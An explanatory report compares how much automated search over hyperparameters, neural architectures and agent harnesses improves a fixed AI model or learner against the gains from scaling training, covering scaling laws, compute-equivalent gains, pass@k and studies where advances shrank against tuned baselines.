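# How far automated search improves a fixed AI model compared with scaling training

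## What is searched, what stays fixed, and how is the gain compared with training?

Automated search improves an AI system by repeatedly proposing variants of it and scoring them on a test. When the budget runs out, the best variant replaces the original. The usual alternative is to scale training, which means training a larger model on more data with more computation. Search seems to need much less computation than a large training run, and language models that read and write code can now propose the variants. Whether search can substitute for training depends first on what the search is allowed to change.

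### Two senses of "fixed"

Some searches keep a learner fixed, meaning a training procedure together with its data and training budget. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, write a learner as a function that takes a data set and a list of settings and returns a trained model. These settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen before training starts. Examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights, the internal numbers that training produces) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). The search varies the hyperparameters or the architecture (the layout of the network) and trains a new model for every candidate. Each candidate gets the same data and budget per run but ends up with different weights.

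In the other kind, the model is fixed, rather than the learner. Training is over, the weights are frozen, and the search rewrites the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model works on a task. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as maximising J(M, H), the average task score of a model M in a harness H, where only H may vary. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small model, gemma-4-26b-a4b, had to process a company's equipment requests while keeping every department within its budget. In a generic harness it got 75.0% of the cases right. An automated search then trimmed the list of available tools, replaced the general instructions with a step-by-step procedure, and added a check that blocks the same message from going to the same person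 twice. The score rose to 98.3%.

Researchers have tuned learners automatically for decades but harnesses for only a few years. The two searches are similar enough that a regularity from hyperparameter tuning is a reasonable first guess about harnesses. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) explicitly modelled harness search on the automated design of neural networks. *AgentSwift* (2025), which describes a search method for agents (models that act over many steps, usually with tools), notes that both searches cover a large space of designs that are expensive to test. Both therefore rely on a limited number of noisy tests, and in both a design that wins on the search tasks may do less well on others.

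It is only a first guess, because a harness can do things that a learning rate can't. Hyperparameter searches pick from a bounded set of values, while a harness search that writes ordinary program code can in principle reach any agent design, as Hu and colleagues point out, since most programming languages can express any computation. The harness also computes while the model works. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a harness that carries out a search procedure can solve problems beyond any model that answers after only a short chain of reasoning. The proof assumes an unproven conjecture of complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰, roughly that circuits of constant depth can't find a path through a network). The paper's experiments fit the theorem. Models trained to reproduce a harnessed system's behaviour performed worse than that system when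 they were the same size, but larger models, longer reasoning or a simpler harness narrowed or closed the gap.

A harness can also fetch information that the model lacks. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Kim and colleagues describe a question that depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness reused the question as its second search query and never retrieved the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the page in 125 of 128 runs, and produced the right answer in 122. Hyperparameter tuning has no equivalent to this. However, retraining can put new knowledge and skill into the weights, which harness search cannot do. So results on learners don't set an upper limit on what a harness can add, or guarantee that it adds anything.

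### The search loop

Both kinds of search run the same loop, starting from a search space, which is the set of candidates the search can propose. For a learner, Bischl and colleagues define this space as a list of hyperparameters with a permitted range for each. Some hyperparameters apply only if another takes a certain value. For a harness, Yang and colleagues let the search change the prompts, the tools, the handling of long histories, the use of sub-agents, and "hooks", small scripts that run whenever the model uses a tool.

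A proposer then suggests the next candidate. On the learner side, methods range from random draws to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks a promising point. On the harness side, the proposer is usually a language model. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave it the complete records of recent runs, the current harness code, notes on earlier proposals and their effects, and documentation of the parts it could edit. Without the notes, the proposer tended to rediscover the same fixes.

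Most of the money goes to evaluating candidates. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of automated network design, notes that the simplest way to judge a candidate is to train it in full and test it on data kept aside, but that the expense limits how many candidates a search can try. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey, lists shortcuts such as extrapolating a candidate's learning curve from the early part of its training. A harness needs no training, but running the model on a set of tasks again and again still costs money. The search set is the tasks or data whose scores guide the search. Yang and colleagues reduced the cost by testing each candidate in stages. They first ran a cheap check for broken code, then reran the same small batch of tasks that had exposed the failures, and used the full validation set only if the candidate improved on that batch.

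The search then keeps a pool of the better candidates, edits them further, and returns the one with the best validation score. That score is biased upward because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. The last step is therefore to test that candidate on tasks held out from the search. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) states the rule for learning algorithms that the test set should be used only for the final assessment of the chosen model.

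Researchers differ in how strictly they separate the examples used for search, selection and testing. Yang and colleagues put 20% of their tasks into training, 20% into validation and 60% into the final test. Kim and colleagues used 300 HotpotQA questions to guide the search, another 300 to choose the winner and another 300 to test it. In their text-classification experiments, however, the same 30 to 50 examples per data set guided the search and picked the winner. Hu and colleagues searched on 20 visual puzzles and tested on 60. With 20 puzzles, each one is worth five percentage points, so small differences between candidates are weak evidence that one is better, even after several repeats.

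### Search cost and running cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) separates the fixed cost of finding a better system, which developers pay once, from the variable cost of using it, which they pay on every task.

Searching over learners can take an enormous amount of computation. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that an early architecture search on CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition data set, took 22,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while a later method took 27. The winning network then takes no more computation to run than any other network of its size and type. A "fixed training budget" is thus a budget per candidate. A search that trains a hundred candidates to completion uses the computation of a hundred training runs, so a fair comparison with scaling has to be against one larger run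 that uses the same total computation.

Harness searches are far cheaper. Each search by Yang and colleagues had a budget of $20, and they calculate that switching from a frontier model to the adapted small model recovers this after 13 runs on average. The frontier model costs an average of $1.74 per task, while the best adapted small model costs about 7 cents. The calculation is a little generous because they ran three searches for every pairing of task and model and kept the best. If all three are counted, the break-even point is still only about 40 runs. Kapoor and colleagues found a break-even point of 1,350 tasks in their experiment, where the search only shortened the prompts and kept the same model.

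Search can lower or raise the cost of running a model. One harness that Yang and colleagues found for gemma-4-26b-a4b cut the cost per task for budget requests from 3.9 cents to 1.7, while another raised it for restructuring code from 4.6 cents to 14.7. When a harness scores higher but makes more model calls, the gain comes partly from the extra computation.

### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

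To weigh search against training, one needs to know what training buys. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss measures how poorly they predict: it is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that in fact followed. Loss falls as training compute grows (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run), and it does so regularly enough for researchers to extrapolate. The standard formula, called a scaling law, is

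L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute, E is a floor, and A and α are constants fitted to measured runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a formula of this type to predict the final loss of GPT-4, with high accuracy, from smaller runs that took up to 10,000 times less compute.

The floor exists because a sentence may continue in several ways, so even an ideal predictor has to divide its probability among them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's loss is exactly the ideal predictor's loss plus a reducible remainder, and that scaling affects only the remainder. The curve flattens as a model nears the floor, which *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives as an argument against straight-line extrapolation.

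The exponent α determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. The best-known fit, Chinchilla, treats model size and data separately. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its loss as 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69, for N parameters and D tokens of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If it is divided between the two to minimise the loss, α is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. At that exponent, ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss.

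With such a curve in hand, any improvement has a price in compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call it the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
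3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The definition assumes that each model makes the best use of its training compute. If an improvement cuts the reducible loss by a fraction x, the gain is (1 − x)^(−1/α). With α at 0.15, a 5% cut is equivalent to about 1.4 times the training compute, a 20% cut to about 4.4 times, and a 50% cut to about 100 times. Modest improvements in loss correspond to large multiples of compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

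The same steepness makes the compute-equivalent gain equally sensitive to the exponent and the assumed floor. At an exponent of 0.10, the 20% cut counts as 9.3 times the compute instead of 4.4. If a search lowers the loss from 2.19 to 2.09 and the floor is 1.69, it removes a fifth of the reducible loss, which is again a gain of 4.4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtract a floor of 1.9 for their own data in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With that floor, the same search removes about a third of the reducible loss and counts as a gain of roughly 17. The method is therefore not precise enough to justify quoting a compute-equivalent gain to two significant digits.

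The gain may also change with scale. An improvement that lowers only the constant A is worth the same multiple of compute at every budget, while one that raises the exponent is worth a larger multiple in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the refinements they tested, all made since 2017 to the transformer (the architecture behind current language models), gave about the same multiple at every scale. The gain from replacing the older LSTM architecture with the transformer grew with scale, from 7.9 times the compute at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. Multiplying separate gains together is also unreliable. The individual gains they measured imply a combined factor of 21.7, but the combination delivered 7.9.

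The estimate of C′ also depends on which family of models the curve comes from, and a family trained on different data would give a different number. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) treats the floor on a given test set as a property of both the training data and the test. If better data lowers the floor, a family trained on the old data may never catch up at any budget, in which case the improvement has no finite equivalent.

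The estimated gain also depends on the benchmark. For Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, Davidson and colleagues estimate gains ranging from none on translation to more than twentyfold on factual questions. They add that a high figure can mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. The ratio is meaningless for tasks that a model cannot attempt on its own, such as those that require running code or browsing the web, so they suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead. This problem affects harnesses most, because much of their purpose is to run code and fetch web pages.

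Even a sound estimate of the gain applies only to the tasks used to measure it. More training tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. So a harness that improves one benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would is not a substitute for a model trained with that much compute.

Harness studies rarely have a family of models from which to draw a curve. More often, they compare the result with a stronger reference in the original harness, either a larger model or the same model at higher reasoning effort. If the improved small model beats a larger one from the same family that took nine times the training compute, the gain is at least ninefold on that benchmark. A comparison with higher reasoning effort gives no such bound, because the extra computation happens when the model is used, not during training.

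### One attempt or many

Loss is a natural score for a learner, but harness studies mostly count solved tasks, and there the number of attempts matters. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, Kim and colleagues run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute the chance that k runs drawn from the n include at least one success:

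pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

They then average over tasks. With 10 runs and 2 successes, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can show very different gains for the same harness. If the success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, pass@1 gains 40 points, but pass@64 gains almost nothing because the old harness already had a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. If the rate rises from zero to 2%, pass@1 gains only 2 points, while pass@64 rises from zero to about 73%. Kim and colleagues call the first kind of change elicitation, because success becomes more frequent on tasks already within reach, and the second expansion, because new tasks come within reach. An average at pass@1 mixes the two. Coverage at large k helps to separate them, though a task with no success in 64 attempts may still be solved in the next thousand.

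Repeated attempts are also an alternative to harness search. They are the simplest form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each task when the model is in use. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system that could submit ten answers per problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. A harness that uses more computation per task therefore needs to be compared with other methods that get the same computation and feedback.

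*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes comparing methods by the logarithm of the failure probability per dollar. For a method that succeeds with probability p at a cost of c dollars per attempt, this is log(1 − p)/c, and lower values are better. Suppose a plain attempt costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time, while an elaborate harness costs $3 and succeeds 50% of the time. Three plain attempts cost the same as one attempt with the harness, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that something, such as a suite of software tests, can pick out the correct answer. Without such a check, extra attempts help only as far as voting or ranking can find the right one.

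## How much does hyperparameter tuning improve a fixed learner?

Hyperparameter tuning is the simplest search over a learner. The gain depends heavily on how good the initial settings were, so a reported gain means little without its baseline.

### How the search methods work

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and trains a model for every combination. Six hyperparameters with five values each require 15,625 training runs. A grid also wastes runs when some hyperparameters hardly matter. If only the learning rate affects the score, a five-by-five grid over the learning rate and one other setting uses 25 runs to test only five learning rates.

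Random search draws every setting at random from its permitted range, so 25 runs test 25 learning rates. It evaluates each candidate and returns the best so far whenever the search stops (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*).

A modest number of random draws often suffices. One draw misses the best 5% of the search space with probability 0.95, so 60 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046. Sixty draws therefore have about a 95% chance of including at least one candidate from the best 5%, however many hyperparameters there are.

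That result concerns rank, and a high rank does not guarantee a good score. If nearly every setting in the space is poor, one from the best 5% may be poor too. If the good settings fill only a thousandth of the space, 60 draws have about a 6% chance of including one. How the draws are spread also matters. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, drew one algorithm's learning rate on a logarithmic scale from about 0.001 to 1, which puts half of the draws below 1/32. A uniform draw over the same range would put only about 3% there. If the scores are noisy, the search may draw a good setting but return a different one.

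Bayesian optimisation starts with a few random trials and fits a surrogate to the results. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the score of any untested setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function then rates untested settings, giving credit for both a high predicted score and high uncertainty. The search trains a model at the top-rated setting, refits the surrogate with the new result included, and repeats. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, note that surrogates based on Gaussian processes generally suit only continuous settings, while tree-based ones can handle any search space.

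Early stopping reduces the compute used per trial. Successive halving gives many candidates a short training run, drops the worst and trains the survivors for longer. If it starts with 81 candidates and keeps the best third each time, all 81 train for one epoch (one pass through the data), 27 for three epochs, nine for nine epochs, three for 27 and one for 81. Even if every round starts from scratch, this takes 405 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 candidates in full. However, it may drop a candidate that improves slowly at first but would do well with more training. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, with settings that range from many candidates with very short first runs to a few candidates that all train in full.

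Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared language-model optimisers, the rules that turn each batch's errors into changes to the weights. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a ranking taken midway could wrongly place a slow starter below an optimiser it would later overtake.

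### Gains over default settings

Probst and colleagues define an algorithm's tunability on a data set as its expected error with a reference configuration minus its expected error with the best configuration for that data set. They measured tunability for six common algorithms on 38 binary classification data sets, using about 2.5 million training runs with random settings. For each data set, they fitted a surrogate model to these runs and chose the configuration it predicted would perform best out of 100,000. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

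The average gain in AUC over the software packages' defaults ranged from 0.010 for random forests to 0.069 for elastic net, a penalised linear model. Probst and colleagues then computed a better default for each learner, the single configuration with the best average result across all the data sets. Tuning gained 0.006 to 0.042 over these. For XGBoost, a package for gradient boosting (which builds many small decision trees in sequence), the gain fell from 0.043 to 0.014, so the better default alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain from tuning for each data set. It does need more computation, because it builds 4,168 trees instead of 500. Support vector machines were the exception. Tuning them still gained 0.042 over the better default, compared with 0.056 over the package default, which suggests that their best settings differ from one data set to the next.

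The averages include some extreme cases. On one data set, tuning raised elastic net's AUC by 0.5, which alone accounts for about half of its average gain of 0.024 over the better defaults. The figures are also estimates of what ideal tuning could reach, and a 60-trial search would usually gain less. A second study, *To tune or not to tune?* (2021), tested 500 configurations on each of 200 data sets and ranked the algorithms similarly, with support vector machines and gradient boosting among the most tunable and random forests among the least.

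*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an actual search improves a model. It ran 16 types of model on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053. It tested most types in three ways: with default settings, with the best of 200 random configurations, and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several configurations. Each configuration had at most an hour of training per data split. Cross-validation inside the training data picked the best configuration, and separate test data scored it. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest set at 1000. A model with a lead of 400 points is expected to win 91% of comparisons.

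| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |

Tuning raises LightGBM's score by 244 points, enough to beat its own default about 80% of the time. It raises CatBoost's score by only 43 points, but CatBoost's default is already within 18 points of tuned LightGBM, a gap smaller than the margin of error (about ±25 points). Switching from LightGBM to CatBoost's defaults therefore achieved nearly as much as trying 200 LightGBM settings, in about a sixtieth of the training time.

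Elo measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also report the gap between each model's error and the best method's error on each data set. By that measure, tuning cuts LightGBM's error by roughly 5% and CatBoost's by a little over 1%, but takes more than 200 times the training time.

Ensembling helps the neural networks most. Tuning raises RealMLP's score by 103 points, and ensembling raises it by a further 220. The ensemble reuses models the search already trained, but its predictions take about 21 times as long, so part of the gain comes from extra computation at prediction time.

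### Advances that shrank once the baseline was tuned

If defaults vary this much in quality, a tuned new method can outperform an untuned old one because of the tuning rather than the method. In an early example from language modelling, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom applied large-scale automatic tuning to several recurrent architectures in 2017. They found that a standard LSTM, properly regularised, outperformed newer designs that were supposed to have replaced it.

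Researchers had also reported that an optimiser called LAMB beat the standard optimiser, Adam, in pretraining the language model BERT at batch sizes of 16,384 and above. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that a retuned Adam reached a lower pretraining loss than LAMB at a batch size of 32,768 (1.277 against 1.342).

In 2025, Wen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, testing AdamW and ten rival optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard optimiser for language models. Sophia and MARS were introduced with claims that they reach the same loss twice as fast. Researchers have claimed the same speedup for Muon and a 1.4-fold speedup for Soap.

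For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one AdamW example, a longer warm-up (the phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. To calculate a speed-up, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss and divided that by the number the other optimiser had used.

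The best speed-up of any rival optimizer over tuned AdamW was 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million, and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. An earlier study had claimed that Muon was consistently twice as fast between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters and the largest amount of data, Muon's lower loss no longer brought better results, with an average score on ten benchmarks of 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW. Much of the discrepancy between the earlier claims and these speed-ups came from the AdamW baseline. Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

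Studies disagree on whether the remaining advantage shrinks with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and a related optimiser, Shampoo, at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They suspect that other studies chose poor settings for their larger models. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated their settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models. A full sweep at that size confirmed the extrapolation to within 0.003 in loss, but only for AdamW, so poor settings for Muon could explain part of the decline in its advantage.

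*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperball, which replaces weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) by holding the size of each weight matrix and each update constant. Combined with Muon, it gave a 20–30% speed-up over versions with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. However, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces the dynamics of such an optimiser by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule, so some of Hyperball's advantage may also come from tuning.

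Tuning does not remove every difference between optimisers. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best optimiser still changes with batch size after independent retuning at each size. A variant of Soap had the lowest loss at a batch size of 128K, and a variant of Shampoo had the lowest at 2M. At 1M the two were almost tied, with losses of 3.2962 and 3.2965.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

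Hyperparameter sweeps on the largest models take too much compute, so developers tune small models and apply the settings to larger ones. One method, Maximal Update Parametrization (muP), adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the best overall learning rate stays roughly constant as the model gets wider.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, where n is the width of the previous layer. A training step changes the weights in a direction that correlates with those inputs, so the effect on the sum grows with n. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers therefore has to shrink as 1/n. If the width grows from 512 to 4,096, for example, it falls to an eighth of its old value. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token instead of adding up inputs, so its learning rate can stay the same.

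In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate muP from the standard scheme. Nearly all of the benefit came from the change to the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard scheme, as they define it, reduces this rate along with those of the other layers, and the reduction holds back learning and makes training unstable.

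The theory behind muP assumes a fixed data set and few training steps relative to the width. Neither assumption holds for real language models, but muP still works fairly well in practice. Qiu and colleagues transferred learning rates from a width of 256 to 2,048 with near-optimal results, though they warn that larger jumps may need a further correction. Other hyperparameters need their own scaling rules. Qiu and colleagues scaled weight decay as 1/width, and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) scales the batch size with the square root of the width.

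The other method is to fit a formula to the best settings at several small scales. For each sensitive hyperparameter h, Wen and colleagues used

h(N, D) = α · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to 12 combinations of model size and data. The "Step Law", which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes, gives power laws of this kind for the learning rate and batch size. Kalra and Barkeshli caution that such formulas may fail outside the range of the fit and need expensive searches to begin with.

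To work out what an error in transfer costs, Kalra and Barkeshli approximate the loss near the best learning rate as

L(ν; n) ≈ L*(n) + ½ · H(n) · (ν − ν*(n))²

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, ν* is its best value at width n, L* is the lowest loss and H measures the curvature of the loss. A learning rate that is wrong by a factor of four raises the loss above L* by four times as much as one that is wrong by a factor of two. Far above the best learning rate, training becomes unstable and the loss rises more steeply than the formula predicts.

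Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. When they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell from about 1.4 times to below 1.1 times, which wasted more than a fifth of the run's compute.

### Added capability or avoided loss?

Tuning mostly recovers performance lost to poor settings. It helps most when the starting settings are poor, as with the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe or the defaults of LightGBM, and much less when someone has already found good ones. A developer who doubles training speed by correcting the learning rate cannot expect to double it again the same way, because tuning can only bring a learner to the best result that its design, data and budget allow.

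The support vector machines show that tuning can also fit a learner to its task, since no default can replace a search when the best settings depend on the data. For a large language model, which developers usually train once on a broad mixture of data, tuning is mainly useful for keeping an expensive run from wasting compute.

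## How much does automated search over architectures and training code add?

Tuning can't take a learner past the limit set by its design, but a new design might. Researchers first automated network design, and more recently have let language models rewrite the whole training program. The gains they report range from a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy to a 52-fold speed-up. Much of that variation reflects how good each starting point was.

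### How neural architecture search works

Neural architecture search looks for the network layout that performs best once trained. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* writes this as two nested problems:

minimise L_val(w*(a), a) over all a in 𝒜, where w*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

Here 𝒜 is the search space, a is one architecture, w are its weights, and L_train and L_val are the training and validation losses. The outer problem is to choose the architecture, but an architecture can't be scored until the inner problem, ordinary training, has been solved to find its weights. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, compare this structure to a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price and then must accept whatever order the retailer finds most profitable.

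Many searches design only a cell, a small graph of operations such as convolutions, and stack copies of it in a fixed skeleton designed by a person. The search spaces can still be very large. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for search methods, contains 423,624 architectures, the search space of the DARTS method has about 10^18, and the earlier NASNet space has 10^35. According to the survey, good networks are easy to find in a small space of hand-picked choices, while a large space of more basic parts takes longer to search but may contain new designs.

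Barret Zoph and Quoc Le popularized architecture search in 2017 with a method based on reinforcement learning. A small neural network, called the controller, generates an architecture one choice at a time. The search trains that architecture and uses its validation accuracy as the reward, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high accuracy. Every reward requires a full training run, which is why the early searches took so much compute.

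Evolutionary methods keep a population of trained architectures. They draw a few at random, copy the best of these with one small change (such as a different operation or a rerouted connection), train the copy and add it to the population. A common variant, regularised evolution, then removes the oldest member instead of the worst, so an architecture that scored well by luck doesn't stay indefinitely.

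Weight sharing reduces the compute needed for a search to roughly that of training one network. The search trains a single large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, and scores each candidate by switching off the rest of the network. ENAS combines weight sharing with a controller. DARTS instead blends all the candidate operations at each position, learns the proportions by gradient descent, and keeps the strongest operations. However, the shared weights are a compromise between many candidates, so a candidate's score may not match what it would achieve with its own weights.

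### The test against random search

By 2019, architecture-search methods had become elaborate, but few papers compared them with a well-run simple baseline. Li and Talwalkar tested random search with early stopping, using about as much compute as DARTS. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with the 56.3 published for ENAS. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS did better than this baseline. But when Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing to random search, it reached the state of the art on Penn Treebank and performed about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10. They also checked 12 architecture-search papers published at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

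*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) used an even weaker baseline, with no search. It compared eight search methods, on five image data sets, with architectures drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks did worse on average than the random ones. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

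The training recipe made a much larger difference. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with several recipes, and accuracy differed by over 3 points between the simplest and the most advanced. With the best recipe, the top random architecture reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result. Part of that recipe is extra compute, used to train wider networks for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The rest consists of techniques such as automatic data augmentation, which people had added by hand.

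Random architectures do so well because architectures in the DARTS space differ little in accuracy. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained 214 random architectures from it in full. The worst reached 96.18%, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%, so picking the best of the 214 gains about half a point over picking one at random. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the ranking considerably. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy comes from the skeleton that people designed, which leaves little for the search to improve.

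These results also cast doubt on comparisons between published search methods. Shukla and colleagues conclude from existing studies that methods that exploit the nested structure of the problem generally beat those that sample architectures. But Lindauer and Hutter warn that results from different papers are not comparable unless they use the same training pipeline.

NAS-Bench-101 contains results for every architecture in its search space, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. A researcher can therefore simulate any search of that space by looking up the results, and can also see what the search missed. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares several methods this way.

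| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Regularised evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Regularised evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Exhaustive search | 423,624 | 94.18% |

The exhaustive search returns the network with the highest validation accuracy. Another network in the space has a higher test accuracy, 94.32%, but a search that chooses by validation accuracy can't be expected to pick it. Random search falls 0.52 points short of exhaustive search, and closing that gap would remove about 8% of the remaining errors.

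Predicting which networks will be accurate can greatly reduce how many a search has to train. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained 172 random networks, fitted a model that predicts accuracy from a network's layout, and then trained only the networks with the best predictions. This method roughly matched exhaustive search after training about 1,000 networks in total. It needed around 220 to reach the test accuracy that evolutionary search had reached after 5,000.

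Random search does worse in larger and more varied spaces, where good candidates are rarer. The method of Wen, Liu and colleagues also clearly beat random search in a space of about 6.6 × 10^17 networks for image recognition on a phone. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google searched over whole learning algorithms built from elementary mathematical operations, and evolution outperformed random search by a margin that grew as the tasks became harder. Evolution in broad spaces also produced the Evolved Transformer and Primer, two variants of the transformer that improved on the original. The random-search critique therefore applies mainly to narrow spaces where almost every candidate is decent, and not to program code, where most random edits break the program.

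### Language models that propose architectures

Because a language model can draw on published research and write code that usually runs, a search that uses one doesn't need a fixed list of operations. Most of this work concerns linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory that each token updates, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length.

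*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which started from a linear-attention design called DeltaNet. A language model reads notes from about 100 research papers and summaries of earlier experiments, then writes a new layer as code. Automated checks reject duplicates and faulty code. The system trains the remaining candidates, and another model analyses the results for the next round. A candidate's score is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

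ASI-Arch used about 10,000 GPU-hours to run 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. In these experiments, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art in their own evaluation. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, was 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

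The gain persisted in the larger model, but it was much smaller on tests that had not guided the search. The best model led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests used in the search and by 0.25 on the six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet on the same 14 tests, which suggests that differences of this size may mean little.

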